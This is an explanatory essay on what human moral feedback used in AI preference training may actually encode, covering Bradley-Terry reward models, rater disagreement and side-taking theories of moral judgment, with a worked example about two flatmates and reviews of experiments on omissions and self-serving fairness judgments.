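# What human moral feedback encodes if moral judgment serves to coordinate sides

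## What is human moral feedback, and what does training take it to measure?

Human moral feedback consists of human verdicts on right and wrong that developers and researchers use to train or test AI models. It includes ratings of how wrong an act was, choices between two of a model's answers to a moral question, and online votes on other people's disputes. The raters who give these verdicts may be paid contractors or Reddit users. Training usually treats the verdicts as somewhat noisy measurements of what people prefer or value. Several theories in psychology and philosophy suggest that moral judgment has a different function, such as helping onlookers take the same side in a dispute, rallying allies, advertising the judge's character, or expressing an attitude and pressing others to share it. If one of these theories is right, a model that learns to reproduce the verdicts may be learning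 something other than what people care about.

An invented dispute helps separate the possibilities. Anna and Ben share a flat. Ben promises to stay in on Friday morning to let in a plumber. On Thursday night his manager offers him an extra shift, and Ben, who needs the money, takes it without telling Anna. The plumber finds nobody home and charges a call-out fee. Anna then tells their mutual friends that nobody should trust Ben, and each flatmate thinks the other has behaved badly. Suppose 100 strangers read the story, and 58 blame Ben for breaking his promise, 9 blame Anna for publicly shaming him over a missed appointment, 24 blame both and 9 blame neither.

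### The forms that moral feedback takes

The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole has 2.8 million weekly visitors (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*). A user describes a personal conflict, and commenters judge whether the poster, the other party, everyone or no one is at fault. After 18 hours, a bot tallies the comments and labels the post. According to the bot's figures for November 2022 to early April 2023, reproduced in *amitheasshole flairs*, 72% of posters were cleared and 16% were blamed. Readers get only the poster's side, which may explain part of that imbalance.

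Researchers turn these votes into data in different ways. *Scruples* (2020) combines 626,714 judgments on 32,766 anecdotes and treats each judgment as an opinion on whether the poster broke a norm. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps the full spread of verdicts on each post, whereas earlier work typically kept only the majority view or the most upvoted comment. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) uses the top comment as a stand-in for ground truth when testing models. A single label would record the flatmates' case as "Ben is at fault" and leave out the other 42 answers.

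Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*, filtered for agreement instead. Their ETHICS dataset has more than 130,000 examples in five parts: justice, virtue, duty, well-being and commonsense morality. For the commonsense part, paid workers wrote pairs of short scenarios, one where the narrator does something clearly wrong and one where the narrator doesn't. Longer scenarios came from a subreddit where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and the researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filter would exclude the flatmates' case. Filtering makes sense for a test, which needs cases where a wrong answer is plainly wrong. But it leaves only verdicts on which people already agree, and they might agree because they share a value, because they all know the same rule, or because they have learned to give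 the same answer.

Comparisons are the most important form of feedback for training. For example, a user asks a chatbot, "Was I wrong to tell our friends about Ben?", the model produces two answers, and a rater picks the better one. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes the variants: five-point scales running from "A much better" to "B much better", eight-point scales that rule out ties, and a thumbs up or down. Some teams also have raters score single answers, for instance from 1 to 5, but developers usually train on the comparisons and keep the scores as side information. Developers also use AI models as raters, and Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI feedback behind the latest models is unknown.

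### From comparisons to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the method up on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watched two clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that until then had only been trained to predict internet text, a stage called pretraining.

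1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to users' requests, and the model learned to imitate them (instruction tuning).
2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a number, so that the answer the contractor preferred in each pair tended to get the higher one.
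4. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning pushed the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model of step 1.

The last two steps make up preference training. In step 4, the reward model judges each answer in place of the raters, so the language model is trained toward whatever the reward model learned from their choices.

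A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. If A is "Ben owes Anna an apology", with a score of 1.5, and B is "Ben did nothing wrong", with a score of 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater picks A. With a gap of 2 the probability is 0.88, and with no gap it is 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one will beat the other.

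Training uses the formula to infer scores from choices. If 73 raters in 100 pick A, the gap that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. In practice, the training data consist of single choices on many different pairs. Each choice adds a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave it. With a gap of 1, a rater who picks A adds 0.31 to the total and a rater who picks B adds 1.31. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the total as small as possible.

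A reward model's predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would predict the same choices as any other pair one point apart. A high score therefore indicates that raters would tend to pick an answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is morally good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

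### One score behind many raters

The r in the formula is the same for every rater, so training assumes that a single hidden score lies behind everyone's choices and attributes the remaining variation to noise. Christiano and colleagues added a little more noise by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes the single shared score as the classical assumption and replaces it with a separate reward function for each type of person.

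The same data can come from raters who all lean mildly one way or from raters who sharply disagree. Suppose again that 73 choices in 100 favour "Ben owes Anna an apology". Every rater might lean mildly that way and answer differently on about one occasion in four, or 73 raters might be certain of it and 27 certain of the opposite. The formula gives a gap of 1 in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a formal result that when raters differ, one cannot tell from pairwise choices alone how preferences are distributed among them, and needs rankings of three or more answers.

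In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never sees, including who the rater is. They proved that when there is hidden context, the single fitted score ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average rate of winning against the others. Suppose 100 raters compare three verdicts on the flatmates: blame Ben, blame Anna, or blame both. 55 raters prefer "Ben", then "both", then "Anna", and the other 45 prefer "both", then "Anna", then "Ben". If raters see every pair equally often, "Ben" wins 55% of its comparisons. "Both" wins 45% of the time against "Ben" and always against "Anna", for an average of 72.5%. The reward model therefore scores "both" highest, although a majority prefers "Ben".

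The 55 could change that by pretending to like "both" least. Its average would then drop to 45%, and "Ben" would rank first. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude more generally that raters can have an incentive to misstate their preferences to steer the model. A rater who does so is using the verdict to bring about a result rather than to report a preference.

In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, the contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of contractors they had never seen with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned therefore carried over to new people, which suggests that raters' judgments have a common component. This evidence is weaker for moral questions, because most of the requests were for writing, brainstorming and similar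 tasks, and the contractors had passed a screening test and worked from detailed written instructions. The common component could be a shared rule or expectation as easily as a shared value.

Practitioners often distinguish the preferences a model is trained on from human values in general. Ouyang and colleagues write that their procedure aligns a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of "human values". *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that the Bradley-Terry model "does not claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic". The mathematics requires only a score that predicts choices. Treating that score as a measure of what people value is a further interpretation. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) lists among the field's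 presumptions the idea that pairwise preferences can serve as a basis of human values.

### Coordination games, conventions and common knowledge

Some of the rival interpretations of a verdict rest on the game-theory idea of a coordination game, in which each person does best by choosing what the others choose. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road face this kind of game. Each cell in the table lists the first driver's payoff, then the second driver's.

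| | Second driver keeps left | Second driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First driver keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First driver keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When two drivers meet on a road, both keeping left is a stable outcome because neither gains by switching alone. Both keeping right is also stable, and neither side is better in itself. A convention is one such solution that stays in place because everyone expects it. *Human and nonhuman norms* describes how the solution to a coordination problem may become the basis of a norm, a shared rule that people expect one another to follow and enforce.

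Where no convention exists, people look for an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Communication and action predictability* gives the example of two people who have agreed on a time to meet in Vienna but not a place. Each has good reason to go to a famous landmark such as Karl's Church. This works as long as each expects the other to think of the church, even if it is neither convenient nor beautiful.

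Such expectations depend on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, offered people a choice between working alone for a certain profit and working together for a potentially higher one, which they would get only if their partner also chose to work together. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger had told both or when each had learned them separately.

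Nobody can hold an endless chain of beliefs in mind. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) tested how people cope with this limit. Participants read about two neighbours who see a car crash in each other's presence. The participants were 87.7% confident that one neighbour knew of the crash, and 72.5% confident when the belief had six layers of "she knows that I know". Confidence in the deeper layers was much lower when the neighbours had learned of the crash separately. People seem to assume the whole chain when an event is public.

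Forms of moral feedback differ in how public they are. The Reddit bot posts its verdict where everyone can see it, and each commenter knows that others are reading. A contractor who ranks answers for a company has no such audience. If moral verdicts serve to coordinate sides, the same person might give different verdicts in the two settings.

### What a verdict could report

Four raters might all answer that Ben was in the wrong and have quite different things behind the answer.

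- The answer may report a value, in the working sense of something a person cares about and would act on at some cost, seen or unseen. This rater keeps promises even when breaking them would go unnoticed.
- It may report a norm. This rater would not mind a missed plumber, but knows that flatmates expect a warning before a change of plan.
- It may be a guess about what others will say, from a rater who has no firm view and picks the likely majority answer.
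- It may report a loyalty. This rater is Anna's friend, or has simply had too many flatmates like Ben, and would have found an excuse for Anna had she missed the plumber.

The dataset records the same label four times. Dataset makers interpret such labels differently. ETHICS presents its labels as shared human values, while *Scruples* presents very similar votes as reports on norms. Some instructions explicitly ask workers to guess how others would respond. For the well-being part of ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank scenarios by pleasantness from the perspective of "a typical person from the US". In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on these methods, Lambert still lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values as an open question.

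There is experimental evidence that other people's answers affect moral verdicts. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 participants judge dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole, then showed some of them how the forum had split, but none of the arguments, and asked again. Participants who saw the split changed sides or became less confident on 15.9% of judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group. Most judgments held, and participants who moved may reasonably have taken the crowd's opinion as evidence about what was right. Even so, a later rater's verdict partly records the opinions of earlier raters.

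Two kinds of theory bear on what a model learns when it is trained to predict such verdicts, and on whether anyone could tell from its behaviour. Side-taking theory is about what moral judgment is for, and holds that it evolved so that onlookers could back the same side. Expressivism is about what moral words mean, and holds that a moral statement expresses an attitude or a plan rather than primarily describing a fact. The purpose of a practice can differ from the meaning of the sentences used in it. Gossip, for example, may exist to keep track of whom to trust, but "Ben broke his promise" means only that he made a promise and did not keep it. Both theories could therefore be true. "Ben was wrong" might express disapproval, and people might habitually voice disapproval because doing so once helped onlookers take the same side.

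## Why would onlookers use moral judgment to choose sides?

Side-taking theory began with a gap in evolutionary accounts of morality. Most of these explain why people behave well, for example why parents care for their children or why Ben might keep his promise to Anna. They do not explain why a third person, unharmed when Ben breaks his promise, would judge him and want him to suffer. In *Mysteries of morality*, DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) use "conscience" for the mechanisms that guide people's own conduct and "condemnation" for those that judge other people's.

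Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban argue that condemnation explains conscience more easily than the reverse. If people punish certain acts, anyone inclined to avoid those acts will escape punishment, so conscience could have evolved as a defence. But an aversion to incest, which guards against the harms of inbreeding, doesn't give people a reason to want strangers punished for it. It is also unclear what condemners gain, since judging takes time and can provoke retaliation. *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013) proposes that condemnation helps onlookers take the same side as one another in a dispute.

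### The onlooker's problem

In *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, DeScioli (2016) imagines a desert island where a much stronger man demands your food. A hand axe will help you more than a moral argument if the two of you are alone, but if fifty people live there, the argument might bring dozens of them to your defence. The prospect of gaining allies explains why victims make moral accusations, but not why the other islanders would listen.

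Onlookers often can't stay out of a fight. In US statistics on assaults from 1993 to 1999, which DeScioli and Kurzban cite, third parties were present in 72% of cases, and roughly half of those third parties became involved. Suppose the flatmates Anna and Ben have eight mutual friends, and each asks all eight for support. A friend who picks a side will damage one relationship. The friend also has to consider which side the other seven will pick, because evenly matched sides are more likely to end up in a long and harmful fight.

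In an invented example, each of the eight onlookers loses one point for every onlooker on the smaller side. If all eight back Anna, the smaller side is empty, so nobody loses any points. If seven back Anna and one backs Ben, each loses 1 point. If they split evenly, each loses 4, for a total of 32.

With these costs, an onlooker who cares only about them should always join the larger group. If the other seven have split four to three, joining the four makes the split 5 to 3 and costs 3, while joining the three makes it 4 to 4 and costs 4. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, everyone behind Anna or everyone behind Ben. But friends who choose at about the same time can't see which group will be larger, so they need something that points them all to the same person.

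### Status, friendship or a shared rule

Onlookers could back whoever has the higher status. Spotted hyenas and many other animals live in ranked groups, and DeScioli and Kurzban report that hyenas who joined a fight between unrelated animals sided with the higher-ranked one 94% of the time. If Ben is the most popular person in the group, all eight friends can predict that the others will back him, so they avoid splitting into opposing sides. But Ben will also win every later dispute, whatever he has done. In a group of ten people with a strict ranking, the person at the bottom would lose to all nine others. DeScioli argues that this threatens everyone except the person at the top.

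Onlookers could instead choose sides by loyalty, each backing the closer friend. This protects Anna from Ben's popularity but splits the group. With four close friends on each side, everyone loses the maximum of 4. If each onlooker were equally likely to be closer to Anna or to Ben, the smaller side would average 2.9 people. Kurzban adds in *The evolved functions of morality* that friends who can count on perfect loyalty will be more careless about conflict and will drag their supporters into more of it. DeScioli compares the build-up of alliances to an arms race, in which everyone seeks allies as protection against everyone else's allies.

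On this theory, moral judgment is another way to choose sides. Onlookers compare what the two parties did and side against the one whose act was worse under a rule they all share. If the rule is that people must keep promises, all eight back Anna. If Anna broke a promise to Ben next month, the same rule would put all eight on his side.

| How onlookers choose | Likely split | Cost to each | Who wins the next dispute |
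|---|---|---|---|
| Back the higher-status party | 8 to 0 | 0 | The same person again |
| Back the closer friend | About 4 to 4 | About 4 | Whoever has more or stronger friends |
| Oppose whoever broke a shared rule | 8 to 0 | 0 | Depends on what each person does |

When onlookers follow a rule, they agree on a side each time without always favouring the same people, which DeScioli calls "dynamic coordination". In the terms of the 2013 paper, they rely on a public signal that comes from the parties' actions, not their identities. The signal has to be public because a promise that only Anna and Ben know about can't coordinate anyone else.

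Onlookers don't need to calculate any of this. In *Morality*, an essay for the Center for Humans and Nature, DeScioli describes the strategy as mostly unconscious, like the evolved programs behind vision and movement. He claims that people who took sides this way did better over evolutionary time and passed on the tendency. A friend who condemns Ben may feel only sincere anger about the promise.

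### What follows from the theory

DeScioli and Kurzban support the theory mainly with evidence about how people judge acts. In one dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. They report that 90% of people said pushing was impermissible, although 90% accepted flipping a switch that would divert the trolley and kill one person to save five. If moral judgment evolved to increase welfare, people should judge both acts the same way, because each kills one person to save five. Kurzban argues that a mechanism for getting everyone onto the same side need not depend on the number of deaths.

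That argument shows that moral judgment could ignore outcomes, but not that it would. "Oppose whoever caused more harm" is also a rule about conduct, and it would also let the winner change from dispute to dispute. Onlookers would prefer to judge acts rather than outcomes only if they found acts easier to agree on, which they often might. Whether Ben promised to stay in and then went out is a yes-or-no question, but Anna's friends and Ben's could argue for weeks about whether a call-out fee outweighs a lost shift. DeScioli and Kurzban similarly suggest that people judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful failures to act because accusations about acts are easier to back up, and an accusation that persuades nobody invites retaliation.

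The theory also implies that very different rules could coordinate onlookers. *More on evolutionary psychology and morality* (2014), a biologist's account of a talk by Kurzban, gives the example of ten housemates. Adam is hungry and eats Bob's lunch, and the other eight have to choose a side. A rule against stealing puts all of them on Bob's side. If Bob had first refused to share, a rule against refusing food to a hungry housemate would put all of them on Adam's side. DeScioli notes that opposite rules like these work equally well, as long as onlookers agree which one to apply.

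For the same reason, a harmful rule can last. Suppose all eight onlookers would be better off without a certain rule. If one ignores it while the other seven follow it, the split becomes 7 to 1 and the dissenter loses 1 instead of nothing, so they would have to drop the rule together. Kurzban's example is an Iranian woman who received 74 lashes in January 2024 for failing to cover her hair in public. Darwin regarded useless and harmful moral rules as errors in a system that evolved to benefit the group. On the side-taking account, they are no more surprising than a country's choice to drive on the left. A rater might therefore condemn Ben under a rule that the rater privately thinks is bad.

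Kurzban accepts one limit on how arbitrary rules can be. New kinds of conflict, such as those over intellectual property, require new rules, and Kurzban believes that cultural selection then weeds out many of the rules that reduce welfare. For example, bans on lending at interest held back economic growth and generally shrank. If this process is strong, the surviving rules will tend to protect things people care about, and verdicts based on them will carry some information about welfare. Kurzban doesn't estimate its strength, and points out that many consensual acts are still crimes.

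The theory can explain why people claim to be impartial even if they aren't. A friend of Anna's who says "I'm backing Anna because she's my friend" gives Ben's friends no reason to do the same, whereas "because Ben broke a promise" is a reason anyone can act on. Kurzban therefore expects people to nearly always claim that they are judging the act, even when they are really helping a friend.

People do sometimes turn against those close to them. David Kaczynski reported his brother Theodore, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people. But the politician William Bulger refused to help the authorities find a brother wanted for 19 murders. DeScioli writes in an essay for the Center for Humans and Nature that people weigh the value of a relationship against what they would lose by opposing other onlookers. This explanation can fit both men's choices, but it can't predict either one unless someone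 measures the two quantities beforehand.

If rules decide disputes, people have a reason to fight over the rules. DeScioli calls moral debates "meta-fights", fights over how to settle fights, and cites experiments in which people argued for the rules that benefited them most. For example, a flatmate who often cancels plans would benefit from arguing that emergencies excuse a broken promise. But a rule that only half the group accepts is no use for coordination, which would explain why people also find moral disagreement uncomfortable and seek consensus.

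The last implication concerns punishment. Suppose a thief who steals $10 has a 50% chance of being caught. Kurzban calculates that a penalty of $20.01 is enough to deter the theft, because half of $20.01 is slightly more than the $10 gained. On the side-taking view, however, people call for punishment to signal which side they are on. Calling for a stern rebuke does that as well as calling for torture, so the size of the penalty can differ greatly from what deterrence requires. The theory allows for extreme penalties, but it doesn't predict when penalties will be extreme or mild.

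DeScioli and Kurzban also distinguish between wanting a wrongdoer punished and wanting to do the punishing. Historically, public executions drew large crowds, who could watch without risking retaliation. A rater who marks Ben's conduct as "very wrong" is in a similar position. The rater may sincerely want Ben punished, but the mark doesn't show that they would give up anything to have him punished, as a value in the working sense requires.

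### Who gains by following the rule first?

The table of strategies compares groups in which everyone does the same thing, but evolution has to start with a few individuals who behave differently from the rest. Suppose all eight onlookers back their closer friend, each is equally likely to be closer to Anna or to Ben, and some then switch to following the rule.

| Onlookers who follow the rule | Average cost to each of the eight |
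|---|---|
| 0 | 2.91 |
| 1 | 2.91 |
| 2 | 2.75 |
| 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0 |

The first person to follow the rule gains nothing. A lone rule-follower is as likely to make the split more even as less even, and half the time has to oppose a close friend. The second follower reduces the average loss by only 0.16, while each new follower from the fifth onwards reduces it by 0.5. In a group where everyone backs the higher-status party, the first follower does even worse. Following the rule changes nothing if it favors the higher-status party, and otherwise leaves the follower alone against seven others and the most powerful person in the group.

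DeScioli concedes that backing status and backing allies are also equilibria, or stable outcomes, and that a person's best move depends on how the rest of the group chooses sides. He therefore expects hierarchy to settle conflicts in some areas of life, alliances in others, and moral rules in still others. In *Alliance Formation in a Side-Taking Experiment* (2018), groups of eight played for real money. Alliances formed quickly, and players who couldn't communicate rarely just backed the stronger party. So the theory is better at explaining why moral side-taking would last than how it began.

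Strong friendships create a further difficulty. Suppose that backing a close friend is worth 2 to an onlooker. If everyone else follows the rule and condemns Ben, one of his close friends can side with him, lose 1 from the fight and still come out 1 ahead. But if all four of Ben's close friends do this, the group splits 4 to 4 again. Everyone then gains 2 from loyalty and loses 4 from the fight, for a net loss of 2. If they had all followed the rule, Ben's friends would have ended at 0 and Anna's at plus 2. Kurzban says that onlookers face "a coordination problem, not a public goods problem". With these numbers, that is true only if a friendship is worth less than 1. If it is worth more, each onlooker does best by backing their friend, although in this example all eight would be better off if everyone followed the rule.

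The framework suggests two possible solutions. The first is that dissent may be more dangerous than assumed. Kurzban notes that joining the majority keeps a person off the losing side, which can suffer badly when a large coalition turns on it. If a lone dissenter lost a further 3, defecting to Ben would no longer be worthwhile. The second is that following a rule might damage a friendship less than it seems. In seven experiments reported in *Standing on principle* (2026), participants read about someone who had to choose between a friend and an acquaintance. They excused disloyalty when the friend had violated the person's own moral principle, but not when the person had other motives or was relying on other people's moral judgments. If Ben is equally forgiving, the loss from opposing him might fall from 2 to, say, 0.5, and following the rule would be worthwhile again. But the participants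 were outsiders who hadn't lost a friend's support themselves. They also already lived in societies with moral principles, so their reactions can help explain how rule-following survives but not how it could have started.

A less risky starting point would be a dispute between two people of equal standing, where no onlooker has a close friend on either side. The first follower would still gain nothing but would also lose nothing, and each later follower would gain a little.

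### How a group comes to share a rule

Everything above assumes that the eight friends have the same rule in mind. Kurzban says people seem to identify the forbidden acts beforehand, so the rule is in place when a conflict breaks out. DeScioli writes that a group needs to "invent and debate moral rules" for its most common fights, such as those over violence, sex and resources, and that people are eager to do so.

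These answers explain why people would take part in such debates, but not much about how the debates end. An argument over which rule to adopt is itself a dispute in which onlookers must choose sides. If they follow status, powerful people will choose the rules, and rules that suit the powerful can bring back the exploitation that moral judgment was supposed to prevent. If they follow their friends, the group may split over the rule as it would have split over the original dispute. *On the origin of laws by natural selection* (2023) accepts much of this. It argues that people can make endless laws about nearly any action, that these laws contradict one another, and that people perpetually battle to control them.

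There is some evidence that talking can help. In the 2018 experiment, some, but not all, of the groups that could exchange public messages agreed to take turns at winning, which let everyone back the same side and evened out the payoffs. This shows that small groups can invent a shared rule when they have something to gain from it, although taking turns doesn't involve judging what anyone did.

Onlookers must agree on how to rank wrongs as well as on which acts are forbidden, because both parties to a dispute have often done something wrong and, under the theory, onlookers should oppose whoever did the more wrong thing. A group with 20 rules has 190 pairs of offences to compare. A common scale of seriousness would settle all of them, and DeScioli and Kurzban note that people readily compare very different offences and sometimes rank them with remarkable consistency. Close cases could still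 divide them. Ben broke a promise, and Anna shamed him in front of their friends. If five of the eight friends think the broken promise was worse and three think the shaming was, each of them loses 3, only 1 less than if they had split evenly by friendship.

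## Do people's judgments fit the side-taking theory?

Side-taking theory predicts that onlookers will use a shared rule to take the same side in a dispute. A direct test would stage a dispute, let onlookers see who broke a rule, and record whether the rule led them to take the same side. The experiments that DeScioli and Kurzban rely on mostly test narrower claims, such as that people judge acts by more than their consequences. Those claims matter because some rival theories seem to predict something else, especially theories in which morality evolved to help others.

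### Killing one brother to save five

Many people refuse to kill one person to save five. If morality evolved to help others, this refusal looks like a mistake caused by following "never kill", a rule of thumb that protects people most of the time but fails in unusual cases such as trolley problems. Kurzban, DeScioli and Fein (2012), in *Hamilton vs. Kant*, reasoned that such a rule should be strongest for the people we most want to protect. They asked 1,290 participants whether they would kill one person to save five, and varied whether the people involved were strangers, friends or brothers. Participants were more willing to kill a brother to save five brothers, or a friend to save five friends, than to kill a stranger to save five strangers.

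The title refers to the biologist William Hamilton, who argued that evolution favours helping relatives in proportion to the genes they share. Full brothers share half their genes on average, so killing one brother to save five gives a net gain of 4 × 0.5 = 2 on Hamilton's scale, while the same trade among strangers gives nothing. Concern for kin therefore favours killing the one brother. If the rule against killing also came from concern for kin, people should not have set it aside where that concern was greatest.

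The design improves on studies that vary only who the single victim is, such as one by Bleske-Rechek, Nelson and colleagues. Someone who won't sacrifice a brother for five strangers might be following a rule or favouring the brother. When all six are brothers, favouritism can't explain a refusal.

But the result fits several explanations of where the rule against killing comes from. Suppose a participant gives the rule a fixed weight of 10, each stranger's life a weight of 1 and each brother's life a weight of 5. Killing a stranger gains four strangers' lives, worth 4, which doesn't outweigh the rule. Killing a brother gains four brothers' lives, worth 20, which does. These invented weights reproduce the finding whether the rule's weight comes from childhood learning, horror at killing, or fear of what onlookers will say. They do so only because the participant also cares about outcomes.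 Participants also reported what they themselves would do, which DeScioli and Kurzban class as conscience, while their theory is mainly about condemning other people.

### Harm by doing nothing

People tend to judge a harmful act more harshly than an equally harmful failure to act, a pattern known as the omission effect. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission strategy*, tested whether people exploit it. They recruited 225 people online for a game in which an "owner" started with a dollar and a "taker" had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of it. If the time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner got nothing, so both ended up with less than if the taker had taken 90 cents. Some takers knew that a third player could then deduct up to 30 cents from their earnings.

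When nobody could punish them, 28% of takers let the time run out, compared with 51% when a third player could punish them. In a second experiment, which had 186 people and added the option of an even split, the threat of punishment raised the share from 21% to 49%. The exact percentages are uncertain because only about 90 people in the first experiment and 70 in the second were takers, but the effect appeared in both.

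In follow-up experiments, takers could reach the 85-cent outcome only by choosing it.

| How the taker came to get 85¢ and the owner nothing | Average deduction | Average deduction for taking 90¢ |
|---|---|---|
| Time ran out (first experiment) | 14.4¢ | 20.8¢ |
| Taker chose it (first follow-up) | 29.9¢ | 18.7¢ |
| Time ran out (second experiment) | 16.2¢ | 24.1¢ |
| Taker chose it (second follow-up) | 27.4¢ | 22.7¢ |

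Punishers considered more than the payoffs, since they deducted much more for the same payoffs when the taker had chosen them. In the first experiment, takers who let the time run out would also keep slightly more after deductions, an average of 70.6 cents compared with 69.2 cents for those who took 90 cents. The results count against the idea that people prefer omissions purely because of a mental error, because there is no obvious reason for such an error to become more common when punishment is possible.

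The psychologist Jonathan Baron (2011), in *Is the act-omission distinction strategic*, objected that letting a timer run out can look like confusion or inattention, so punishers may have been lenient because they weren't sure the taker meant any harm. Earlier studies had made intentions equal and still found an omission effect. Baron also pointed to vaccination, where people favour inaction even though others are more likely to punish a failure to vaccinate. Even if takers let the timer run out to avoid punishment, that doesn't explain why punishers are more lenient towards omissions.

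DeScioli, Bruening and Kurzban (2011), in *The omission effect in moral cognition*, tested whether people judge omissions less harshly because omissions leave less evidence to support an accusation. In their experiments, some perpetrators let a victim die after pressing a button that plainly had no effect on the victim but showed that they had opted out of a rescue. Participants judged them as harshly as perpetrators who had caused a death directly. This is hard to explain if people condemn only those who cause harm, because the button caused none. But the result doesn't rule out Baron's first objection, because the button both gives onlookers evidence and removes any doubt that the perpetrator decided not to help.

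In *Patterns of Moral Judgment Derive From Nonmoral Psychological Representations*, Cushman and Young (2011) traced the omission effect to ordinary thinking about causes. In one of their stories, a driver rushing five sick people to hospital knocks a climber off a cliff with a cord hanging from the car. In the matching story, the driver fails to slow down so that a falling climber can grab the cord. They also wrote versions with a rock instead of a climber and a trip to the theatre instead of the hospital, so that nobody did anything wrong. They concluded that acts seem worse than omissions mainly because people see acts as more of a cause. If so, the omission effect needs no mechanism for choosing sides. Cushman and Young also warned that readers may perceive different intentions in two stories that state the same one, which makes it harder to rule out intention as an explanation in the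 button experiments.

An independent team tested the evidence explanation more stringently. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) ran economic games with 580 people in total. In their main study, groups of five played repeated rounds for money. One player could press a red button to gain 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Either of two others could undo the loss by pressing a green button, which cost 40 units, split between them if both pressed. The harm lasted only if the first player acted and both of the others refused to help. An unaffected bystander proposed fines, and the victim accepted or rejected them.

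The bystander knew who had refused to help, yet on average participants still preferred to punish the people who had acted. If people blame omissions less because they are hard to prove, this preference should have disappeared. A defender of this explanation could reply that not pressing a button might still look like hesitation, whereas pressing an opt-out button cannot. Participants also fined the refusers substantially, and many considered it equally fair to punish both.

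A second version of the game fits side-taking theory better. The harm now required two acts and only one refusal, so punishing the lone refuser was the more efficient way to protect the group. This affected participants' punishments a little, but less than the difference between acting and refusing did. A system designed purely to deter harm would have punished the refuser. But the punishments also matched what participants considered fair, so a learned norm explains them at least as well as side-taking does.

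DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban's most useful result for the theory may be that onlookers and victims judged the same acts differently. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the third players, who were onlookers, rated running out the clock at 4.3 and taking 90 cents at 5.5. The owners, who lost the money, rated them 4.4 and 4.6, a difference that could easily be chance. The second experiment showed the same pattern. Apparently onlookers cared how the taker got the money, while victims mostly cared that it was gone. A rater who reads about Anna and Ben is an onlooker, so moral feedback may give more weight to how a harm came about than its victims would.

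### Arguing for the rule that pays

Side-taking theory also implies that people in a dispute will promote rules under which they win. In *Equity or equality* (2014), DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues ran three experiments in which pairs worked for a shared cash reward. A "typist" transcribed three paragraphs and a "checker" transcribed one (Newswise, *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others*, 2014). The typist then chose between an even split and a 75% to 25% split in proportion to the work.

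Most typists took 75% of the money. They also rated the proportional split as fairer and more moral, while checkers rated the even split that way. Participants who rated the two rules before and after learning their role changed their ratings within minutes. In the last experiment, each partner transcribed one paragraph, so typists had no extra work to justify a larger share. In that experiment, 78% of typists split the money evenly, and typists no longer changed their moral views to suit themselves.

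These ratings can't simply have reflected stable values, because the same people gave different ratings a few minutes apart. In the last experiment, the typists stopped favouring the uneven split. DeScioli and colleagues attribute this to the need to persuade others, but the typists may have stopped because they could no longer find a reason to believe the split was fair. People can convince themselves of a convenient principle without thinking about an audience.

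*Egocentric Fairness Perception* found a similar pattern in a different game, where one player proposes how to divide money and the other can reject the offer. Participants who cared mostly about their own payoff usually offered an even split when they had contributed little and a proportional one when they had contributed a lot. The study attributes this to an egocentric bias in what people perceive as fair. The finding makes it more likely that people judge fairness in self-serving ways, but it doesn't add support for the side-taking explanation.

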